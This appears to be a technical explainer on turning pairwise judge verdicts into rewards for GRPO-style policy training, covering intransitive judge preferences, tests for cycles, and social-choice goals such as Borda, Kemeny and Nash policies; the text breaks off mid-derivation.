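# Intransitive preferences and the choice of anchor in pairwise rewards for policy optimization

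## How a pairwise judge becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences trains a language model with a judge that sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This pairwise judge may be a person, a reward model (a neural network trained on earlier human choices) or another language model, and it may return a verdict or a probability. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as fiction, advice and research reports. Mathematics and programming problems usually don't need a pairwise judge, since a program can check the result and return a 1 or a 0.

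A pairwise judge compares two answers, but the training algorithm needs a separate numerical reward for each one. The trainer therefore has to decide what to compare each answer with and how to convert the verdicts into rewards. An anchor is an answer that others are compared with. If a single quality score per answer explains all the judge's verdicts, every anchor gives the same ranking. But if the preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the choice of anchor can determine which answer the model learns to give.

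### One step of GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a rule for selecting actions, possibly at random. Here the action is a whole answer, so the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one answer that the trainer samples from the policy during training, and the rollouts for the same prompt form a group.

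Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, works on one group at a time. The older method PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the group's mean reward as the expectation. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

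advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of rollout i carries this same number into the update. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Two brakes limit the change: a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from straying too far from a reference copy of itself.

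Suppose a judge scores four rollouts on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives them 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.022, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Published formulas differ slightly. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) divides the squared deviations by G, as this example does, while Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, divide by G−1, which would shrink the numbers to 1.16 and 0.39 and leave their order alone.)

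Because of the division, only a reward's relative position in the group affects its advantage. Rewards of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 would produce the same four advantages as the scores above, although they span the whole scale and those scores span only 0.06 of it.

### Scores or comparisons

The scores in that example sit close together because real ones often do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, report that as a policy improves, its answers become more alike and the judge's scores bunch into a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 0.9. They also had the judge score the same rollouts repeatedly. For the query they show, the scatter between repetitions was about as large as the differences between rollouts. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation and turns that scatter into full-sized advantages. Here is what could happen if the judge in the example read the four rollouts a second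 time:

| Rollout | First score | Advantage | Second score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | +1.34 | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.86 | +0.45 | 0.88 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.82 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | −1.34 | 0.86 | +0.45 |

No score moved by more than 0.04, yet rollout 1 went from the strongest push upwards to a push downwards.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rating of one item in isolation has no grounding, so consistency depends entirely on the human rater. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a system for writing research reports, tried a three-step scale for each criterion and got a score of about 1 in roughly half of all cases. Scores can also drift away from quality during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a story-writing model on absolute scores from a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its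 maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version showed no consistent improvement.

When a judge compares two answers, each gives it a reference point for the other. Motwani and colleagues tested whether a small model could use this. The model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story with the most wins. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred these picks to a single sampled story more than half the time, even when the small model had only two stories to choose from, and the margin grew with the number of candidates. So the small model's comparisons contained information that it was not yet using when it wrote.

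*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparing rollouts improves training by varying only the reward and keeping the policy, data, judge and number of steps fixed. After one pass through the data, a policy trained on its win rate against the other rollouts scored 46.25 on a research-report benchmark. GRPO with absolute scores reached 42.79 when the judge scored each criterion separately and 38.60 when it gave one overall score. After the second pass the gap had widened, with scores of 50.57, 41.20 and 32.14 respectively. But GDPO, a variant that normalises each criterion's absolute scores before adding them up, reached 50.71. Some of the apparent gain from comparing rollouts may therefore come from avoiding a poor way of combining scores.

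Shen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four benchmarks. A reward from pairwise ranking gave an average score of 61.49, compared with 54.77 for GRPO with absolute scores. Nearly all of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, which grade a model by comparing its answers with a baseline model's. The pairwise reward was ahead by 0.20 points on WildBench and behind by 0.40 on WritingBench. In both this experiment and that of Yang and colleagues, the model that supplied the training reward also graded the test, so the trained policies may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Motwani and colleagues used human raters, who preferred the trained model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. But their method also introduced new criteria during training, so the figure does not isolate the effect of comparing answers.

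Some evidence instead favors absolute scores over pairwise comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the less preferred answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the pairwise verdict in about 35% of cases, but flipped the order implied by absolute scores in only 9%. When answers were deliberately equal in quality, the judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models still picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and that these verdicts often flipped when the comparison was repeated. Stronger judges may well do better.

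Pairwise comparison therefore spreads out the bunched scores, but it reduces the noise only if the judge orders answers more reliably in pairs than one at a time. Under GRPO, a wider spread alone has no benefit, as the identical advantages above show. It matters more in Dr. GRPO, the variant that Motwani and colleagues used, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the top rollout's advantage would be 0.03 with the bunched scores and 0.5 with the evenly spread rewards.

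Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments. Scoring a group of G rollouts takes G judgments, while comparing every pair takes G(G−1)/2, which for eight rollouts means 28 instead of 8 (*Think Before You Score*, 2026). Judging each pair in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues do to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first, doubles the number again. A trainer can reduce it by comparing each rollout with a few partners or with one reference answer, but the rewards then depend on the partners. The *QUEST* developers ran into this problem when they compared their model's reports with those of a stronger teacher model. The judge returned "lose" almost every time, which left nothing to learn from. A weaker opponent would have fixed that, but changing the opponent's strength can't fix a cycle in the judge's preferences.

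### The preference matrix and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference matrix contains a pairwise judge's preferences for every pair in a given set of answers. The entry in row i and column j is P(i beats j), the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) require that P(i beats j) = 1 − P(j beats i). The entries above the diagonal therefore determine those below it, and each diagonal entry, which compares an answer with itself, is 0.5.

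The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to compress such a matrix. It gives each answer i a single score sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. Most reward models use this formula. They are trained on pairs of answers but then score one answer at a time, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes them as still the mainstream choice for tasks that no program can check.

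The model implies that odds multiply across any three answers. If A beats B with odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 2, then A must beat C with odds of 27 to 2, a probability of 0.93. The model also implies that the choice of anchor doesn't change how answers are ranked, because an answer with a higher score is more likely to beat any given anchor.

A judge can violate this prediction mildly or severely. For a mild case, suppose answer A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.93. These preferences are still transitive in the ordinary sense, because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A usually beats C. But no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three probabilities, and the choice of anchor already affects the ranking. A ranks first against every anchor, but when A itself is the anchor, C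 ranks above B because C beats A 30% of the time and B beats A only 10% of the time, even though the judge prefers B to C.

Preferences are intransitive when the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A judge who weighs several qualities at once can produce a cycle, and so can a vote among people whose individual preferences are transitive.

### One cycle and three anchors

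Reversing a single entry of the last example creates such a cycle. Let P(A beats B) = 0.9 and P(B beats C) = 0.6 as before, but let C now beat A, with P(C beats A) = 0.7. The full preference matrix is:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

No scalar score can reproduce this table. The first majority requires A to score higher than B, the second requires B to score higher than C, and the third requires C to score higher than A, so the three requirements contradict each other. The same contradiction arises under Bradley-Terry and any other rule by which the higher-scoring answer wins more than half the time. More generally, Colaço Carr and colleagues state that every scalar reward function can be written as a pairwise preference function, but some preference functions correspond to no scalar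 reward.

GRPO nevertheless needs one number per rollout. Suppose that a group consists of one copy each of A, B and C, and that the trainer rewards each rollout with its probability of beating a single anchor. The rewards for a given anchor are then simply one column of the matrix, and the advantage formula turns them into the following pushes:

| Anchor | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C | Best answer |
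|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.27 | −1.34 | +1.07 | C |
| B | +1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 | A |
| C | −1.34 | +1.07 | +0.27 | B |

Answer C scores highest when A is the anchor, A when B is the anchor, and B when C is the anchor. The judge is the same in all three cases and the numbers contain no noise, yet answer A gets the strongest upward push with one anchor and the strongest downward push with another. A trainer who used only A as the anchor would steer the policy towards C, which loses to B in 60% of comparisons, and could not detect this from the training reward.

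The trainer first tests whether the judge's verdicts fit one score per answer, because if they do, the choice of anchor matters far less. If the verdicts contain cycles, the trainer next has to choose a goal, since "the best answer" no longer has an obvious meaning. One candidate is a Nash policy, a distribution over answers that no other policy beats more than half the time. The goal affects which comparisons are worth running, and the trainer must then convert their results into rewards. After training the policy, the trainer checks it against opponents other than the anchors used in training.

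## Testing whether the judge's preferences run in cycles

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Averaging repeated verdicts on the same pair reduces random error. Judging each pair in both orders cancels much of the position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. But some cycles come from how the judge weighs the answers or how several people's opinions combine. Repeating the comparisons, however many times, doesn't remove these cycles or the reward's dependence on the anchor.

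### Where cycles come from

A group of people can produce a cycle even if each of them is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox, and a reward model trained on pooled votes can inherit the cycle. A single language model might also have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model absorbs incompatible values from the many people who wrote its training text and from the annotators who later rate its answers, in which case repeated calls to one judge would resemble a vote.

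Pooling can't explain every cycle, though. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in any mixture of such rankings, the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. In the cyclic preference matrix of the previous section, they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 2.2, so no population of people with consistent rankings could have produced that matrix.

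One judge who weighs several features can produce a cycle alone. Suppose three answers have these levels of quality, where a higher number is better:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three features. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Colaço Carr and colleagues trace this pattern to a 1954 paper by May. The cycle arises because the judge counts features and ignores how large the differences are. A judge who added up the levels would give each answer 6 and call every pair a tie.

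*Beyond Arrow* (2026) also looked for cycles in benchmark results. For each subject in a general-knowledge test, it compared pairs of language models by majority vote across three metrics, drawn from a set of six that included accuracy, running time and output length. Cycles among the models were widespread when the vote combined accuracy and efficiency metrics.

In Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments with gambles, some people seemed to follow a related rule, choosing the larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly equal but the better chance when the difference was large. A judge of written answers might similarly prefer the better-written one unless the other has at least two fewer factual errors. If A is the best written and has two errors, B is second best and has one, and C is the worst written and has none, then A beats B and B beats C on style, but C beats A on errors.

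### When the criteria change with the pair

Tversky's rule changes which feature decides as the pair changes. Some developers build this into the judge on purpose. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, describe a judge called OpenRS that first lists the differences between answers i and j. From this list and a general guideline, it writes K criteria with weights w₁ to w_K. It then gives a verdict v on each criterion, from −2 if i is clearly worse to 2 if i is clearly better. A program outside the judge computes the weighted average:

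s(i, j) = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

A positive score means i wins. Jia and colleagues run every benchmark comparison in both orders and record "Same" if the two results contradict each other. In training, they compare each rollout with one anchor from its group and use s as the reward, plus a bonus or penalty for requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit.

If the criteria and weights stayed fixed for a prompt, and each verdict were simply the difference between two quality levels, this rule could not produce a cycle. The sign of s would depend only on which answer had the higher weighted total. The guarantee disappears when the weights depend on the pair. Take the three answers in the table above, and suppose that the judge gives weight 3 to the criterion on which the two answers differ most and weight 1 to the others:

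| Comparison | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | s | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 × (+1) | 1 × (+1) | 3 × (−2) | −0.8 | B |
| B against C | 1 × (+1) | 3 × (−2) | 1 × (+1) | −0.8 | C |
| C against A | 3 × (−2) | 1 × (+1) | 1 × (+1) | −0.8 | A |

So B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one the two-out-of-three rule produced with the same answers. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove the cycle, because swapping two answers only reverses the signs.

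The example shows that such a rule can produce cycles, but not how often OpenRS produces them. Writing criteria this way also improves accuracy. With their largest Qwen judge, Jia and colleagues measured 90.7% accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answers with known preferences. Accuracy fell to 88.9% when the judge skipped the list of differences, and to 86.2% when it wrote the criteria from the prompt alone. Fixing one set of criteria per prompt may therefore remove a source of cycles but make verdicts less accurate. A trainer who keeps the adaptive criteria should test for cycles separately, because a training run with one anchor per group never compares three answers with one another.

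### Random error and position bias

Cycles can also appear when the judge has no circular preference. If it ranks A above B and B above C, one mistake in comparing A with C completes a cycle. Position bias can also produce a cycle, even without random mistakes. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce one if the trainer shows A before B, B before C and C before A. Reversing the order within each pair flips every verdict, which exposes the bias.

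### Running the test

The trainer starts by sampling groups of rollouts from the policy, preferably for a few hundred prompts of the kind used in training. Answers from a benchmark are a poor substitute because cycles depend on how similar the answers are, and rollouts from a single policy are usually close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found about twice as many intransitive verdicts among three models of similar strength as among three of clearly different strength.

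The judge then compares every pair in both orders, several times per order, with the same instructions and settings as in training. The average over all calls estimates P(i beats j), and the answer with the majority wins the pair. If sᵢ is the number of pairs that answer i wins in a group of n, then

cyclic triples = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2

The first term is the total number of triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others, and answer i does this in sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2 triples. Subtracting these triples for every answer leaves the number of cycles. In a perfectly ranked group of four, the answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 pairs, and the formula gives 4 − (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0. If they win 2, 2, 1 and 1 pairs, it gives 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.

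*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) converts this count into a coefficient of consistency between 0 and 1. The coefficient equals 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the maximum possible, which is 20 of the 56 triples in a group of eight. The formula requires a winner for every pair, so the trainer should report ties separately. If a pair's verdict reverses when the two responses swap places, it is better to treat the pair as a tie.

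The full test takes 280 calls for a group of eight, because the judge compares each of the 28 pairs five times in each of the two orders. Pokharel and colleagues show that the trainer can skip pairs at random and still get an unbiased estimate of the share of cycles from the triples with all three verdicts. But if the judge sees only 40% of the pairs, just 0.4³ = 6.4% of triples have all three verdicts, or between three and four per group of eight on average, so the trainer needs more prompts.

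### How many cycles noise would produce

A few cyclic triples prove little, because a consistent judge that makes mistakes will produce some as well. Suppose the judge ranks A above B above C and gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle arises in two ways. Either only the verdict on A and C is wrong, with probability e(1−e)², or the verdicts on A and B and on B and C are wrong while the third is right, with probability e²(1−e). Added together, these give

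P(cyclic triple) = e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)

A judge that flips coins has e = 0.5 and produces cycles in 25% of triples. The trainer can also estimate the rate of cycles expected by chance directly from the repeated calls. Two calls on the same pair disagree with probability 2e(1−e), so the chance rate of cycles is half the rate of disagreement.

Repeating each comparison separates noise from a real cycle. If the trainer takes the majority of several calls, a consistent judge's errors become rarer and its cycles disappear, but a judge with circular preferences produces more cycles because the majority verdicts reflect those preferences more reliably. The table compares the judge from the previous section's cyclic example with two consistent judges, whose error rates are 13.6% and 20%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, verdicts flipped between identical calls at an average rate of 13.6%, and 28%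 of the questions had a flip rate above 20%.

| Calls per pair | Consistent judge, e = 13.6% | Consistent judge, e = 20% | Judge with a real cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 16.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 9.3% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 56.7% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 66.0% |

The columns for the consistent judges probably overstate the effect of noise, because they use the same error rate for A against C as for the two closer pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A against C is easier to judge. If the judge errs 20% of the time on each close pair, its odds of being right are 4 to 1 on each. These multiply to 16 to 1 for A against C, which is an error rate of 5.9%. The chance of a cycle with one call per pair is then 7.5% instead of 16%.

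The trainer can also check the direction of the cycles. Under Bradley-Terry, single calls produce both directions equally often. The judge with the real cycle produces A over B over C over A with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, and the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012. A difference that large rules out a Bradley-Terry model with one score per answer, even before the trainer has enough calls to be sure of every majority.

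These calculations assume that errors are independent across calls. A judge running at temperature zero, where it always takes its most probable next token, may repeat the same mistake. Rewording the instructions between calls helps somewhat. But a mistake that persists in both orders and across several wordings will also occur during training, where it affects the policy just as a real preference would.

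### Measured rates

Published cycle rates range from below 1% to almost 70%, mainly because papers measure different things. For example, a judge might rank eight answers in a clear order, except that the fourth, fifth and sixth form a cycle. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports the share of triples that are cyclic, which here is 1 in 56, or 1.8%. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cycle Incidence Rate, the share of prompts whose verdicts contain any cycle, which would be 100% if this were the only prompt. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the answers that belong to a cycle, which gives 3 out of 8, or 37.5%.

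| Study and judge | Answers per group | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Intransitive triples | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Intransitive triples | 20.9–22.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, five judges | 4 | Prompts with any cycle | 5–9% |
| Gupta and Kumar, four judges | 8 | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar, four judges | 8 | Prompts with any cycle | 33–67% |
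| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | Answers caught up in cycles or reversals | 68% |

For each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark, Xu and colleagues had the judge compare three models' answers in pairs, in both orders and with two calls per order. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 3.98% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.45% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed above 20% regardless of the gap in strength, not far from the 25% expected of random verdicts. Much of its intransitivity is explained by sensitivity to the order of the answers. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts reversed when the answers changed places.

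Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaging its verdicts produced 17 to 44% fewer intransitive cases than showing each pair once in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging produced slightly more. When a judge with a strong position bias gives contradictory verdicts in the two orders, they average to a probability near 0.5, and small fluctuations then decide which response counts as preferred. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced intransitive cases marginally, while asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity.

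Liu and colleagues measured the Cycle Incidence Rate on groups of four answers from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three rejected ones. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A little noise is enough to produce such rates. If a judge always recognized the correct answer, only the three rejected ones could form a cycle, and random errors on about 5% of the comparisons among them would produce a rate of 5%.

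The Cycle Incidence Rate also depends on how often the judge declares a tie, because Liu and colleagues leave ties out of the count. With one set of instructions, the judge Qwen3-32B had a rate of 6.7% and an accuracy of 85.7%. More cautious instructions led to more ties, and the rate fell to 2.3% while accuracy fell to 76.8%. A low rate can therefore mean that the judge declared ties on hard comparisons.

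Gupta and Kumar had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three calls per pair. Most documents had few cycles or none, while a few had many. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples of summaries were cyclic for the judge Mistral-Small-3.1. Coin flips would give 14 on average, so the judge may have been little better than guessing on that document. With three calls per pair, the two summaries can't each come first equally often, so position bias may account for some of the cycles. An average over all prompts hides the few with many cycles, so a trainer should look at the rate for each prompt and could drop the worst ones from the training set.

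The ELSPR figure is so high because Yu and colleagues treat a verdict that reverses when the two answers swap places as a tie, and a tie as a win for both sides. They then count an answer as intransitive if it belongs to a cluster whose members can all reach one another through a chain of wins. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst reverses with the order. A chain of wins runs from the best answer down to the worst, and the tie links the worst back to the best. All seven answers count as intransitive, although no three of them form a cycle of clear verdicts. The 68% for Qwen2.5-Max therefore mixes cycles with position bias and is not comparable with the other rows.

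Yu and colleagues also tested whether training could make a judge more consistent. They collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, removed the roughly 20% that conflicted with an overall ranking, and trained a smaller Qwen model on the rest. Its inconsistency rate was 50.5%, compared with 64.3% after training on all the verdicts. Its accuracy, measured by agreement with human annotators, rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

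Human data are scarcer. Yu and colleagues cite a 65.7% agreement rate between annotators. If the disagreements were random and a different person judged each pair, about 17% of triples would contain cycles, which is half the 34.3% disagreement rate. This estimate is rough because real disagreements are partly systematic. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of about 2.6 rankings fitted people's choices in moral dilemmas about a runaway car better than a single ranking did, as expected when many people's opinions are pooled.

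### Are the observed cycles noise?

Liu and colleagues argue that most cycles are noise. They assume that every group of answers has a true ranking and that each verdict matches it with the same probability, above one half. A wrong verdict between two answers far apart in the ranking then contradicts many correct verdicts about the answers in between, so wrong verdicts appear in more cycles than correct ones. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85.2% of the verdicts that their method flagged were wrong. This supports removing flagged verdicts before training if the assumption holds. But the simulations start from a true ranking, so they can't show that a real judge has one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that answers with different strengths can produce genuine cycles, and that their method may then discard valid preferences.

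The low rates for stronger judges fit this view. In the studies with clear cycles, random errors on a few percent of majority verdicts would be enough to explain most of the figures. Xu and colleagues found more cycles when answers were close in quality, which also seems natural if noise causes them. However, a judge who weighs several features would show the same pattern, because the weighing decides the verdict when the answers are about equally good overall but doesn't matter when one answer is better on every feature.

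Xu and colleagues found better evidence for real cycles by looking separately at instructions where all three of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts stayed the same in both presentation orders. Some cycles remained, so position bias can't be the only cause. With two calls per order, though, a few of these cycles could still be random errors.

Chawla and colleagues repeated their calls more systematically. Seven open-weight models compared every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each comparison used four wordings and both orders. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. Any judge that adds independent, identically distributed noise to one score per item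 meets this condition, whatever the noise distribution. They measured how far the models fell short of the condition on average and compared this with the shortfall that a single score per item could produce by chance.

The shortfall was significant for nearly every combination of model and task, and it remained significant with the wording and order held fixed. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

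This is strong evidence against a single score plus noise, but weaker evidence for cycles. The previous section's mild example, in which A beats B with probability 0.9 but beats C with probability only 0.7, falls short by 0.2 although it contains no cycle. The items were also much simpler than the long answers a policy writes. Since the models failed the test even on city populations, where a true order exists, a persistent inconsistency may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge rather than a considered preference.

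Pokharel and colleagues offer a different argument, based on three small models that ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Under an evenly spaced Bradley-Terry model, the share of cyclic triples should fall rapidly as the number of items grows, but in their data it stayed about the same. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever produced the verdicts.

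They also found that, of the three models, Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets but had the lowest coefficient of consistency on three of them. If random error were the main cause of the cycles, the model with the most cycles should also have had the least stable rankings.

One score plus noise seems to describe most judges poorly, though strong judges show clear cycles in only a small share of triples. Both can be true because a judge can depart systematically from Bradley-Terry without reversing any majority. Even with such mild departures, changing the anchor can change how the other answers rank. None of these studies covers the strongest judges of late 2026 or measures rollouts in the middle of a training run, so published rates can't replace a test of the trainer's own judge.

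If the cycles fade as the number of calls to the judge increases, more calls or a less noisy judge will fix most of the problem, and the remaining random errors will partly cancel out over many training steps. If the cycles persist, the errors won't cancel, because a real cycle pushes the policy in the same direction at every step when the anchor stays the same. The trainer then has to decide which direction is right.

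## Choosing a goal when no answer beats all the others

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats each of the others in more than half of their comparisons. If a prompt has one, that answer is a natural target for training, even if the other answers form cycles. The running example has none, since A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C beats A with probability 0.7.

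Larger sets of candidates are more likely to lack a Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulated elections with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates but 59% with fifty. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar decline for larger sets of search-engine ranking methods.

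Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, offers several goals for this situation. They lead to different results in the running example, so the trainer has to choose one.

### The highest average win rate

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that amounts to ranking answers by their average win rate against a stated set of opponents. In the running example, A averages (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60, C averages 0.55 and B averages 0.35, so A is the Borda winner.

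Most developers of reward models already use this goal, although they seldom describe it that way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the trainer has unlimited data and fits a separate Bradley-Terry score to each answer. If the model predicts too low an average win rate for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit. So at the best fit, every predicted average equals the observed one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the answers by their observed average win rates, which is Borda's order.

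For the running example, with every pair compared equally often, the best scores are about 0.14 for A, 0 for C and −0.55 for B. They imply these probabilities:

| Comparison | Judge | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| C beats A | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The fit reproduces all three average win rates but reverses two of the three majorities. It lowers each probability around the cycle by 0.23, just enough for one set of Bradley-Terry scores to produce all three. A policy that maximizes the fitted score always gives answer A, which loses to C in 70% of comparisons.

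The average win rate is a sensible goal if the trainer knows which opponents matter, for instance because the model will compete with particular rivals. It also favors answers that do reasonably well against many others. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A more serious defect is that Borda's rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner with an average win rate of 0.55, but Borda's rule picks Y, which averages 0.70 because it beats the weak answer Z so often. According to a table by Brandt in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, the rule can even reject a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first.

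### Counting victories and ordering the answers

Copeland's rule ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in more than half of comparisons. It always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and it doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, which a judge may get wrong. But in any cycle of three, including the running example, each answer beats one other, so all three tie. The rule also treats a win probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

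A trainer can end up with Copeland's rule by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. An answer's average win rate then becomes the share of opponents it beats.

Kemeny's rule looks for the order of all the answers that contradicts the judge least. For each possible order, the trainer adds up the probabilities of the verdicts that go against it. The order C, A, B gives 0.3 for the pair C and A, 0.1 for A and B, and 0.6 for C and B, which makes 1.0 contradicted verdicts out of three on average. The other five orders give between 1.2 and 2.0:

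| Order, best first | Expected contradictions |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 1.0 |
| A, B, C | 1.2 |
| A, C, B | 1.4 |
| B, C, A | 1.6 |
| C, B, A | 1.8 |
| B, A, C | 2.0 |

In a cycle of three, the best order always overrides the weakest majority, here B's over C, so C comes first. This rule, too, puts a Condorcet winner first if one exists, and it makes good use of the margins. It is attractive if the trainer needs a ranking, for example to clean up the verdicts before fitting a score. But a policy that learns to give C would still lose to B 60% of the time.

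### The Nash policy

A Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time, avoids this weakness by mixing answers. Germain Kreweras described such mixtures in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries. Dudík and colleagues called them von Neumann winners, after John von Neumann, whose 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that every preference matrix has at least one.

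The theorem concerns two-player games. In this game, each player chooses a policy, the judge compares one answer from each policy, and the preferred answer wins. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can expect to win more than half the time if both play optimally. A Nash policy is an optimal way to play this game.

To find it in the running example, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy gives A, B and C. An opponent who always gives A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.9b + 0.3c. Since a + b + c = 1, this exceeds one half by 0.4b − 0.2c. The same calculation for the other answers gives:

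- always A: 0.4b − 0.2c
- always B: 0.1c − 0.4a
- always C: 0.2a − 0.1b

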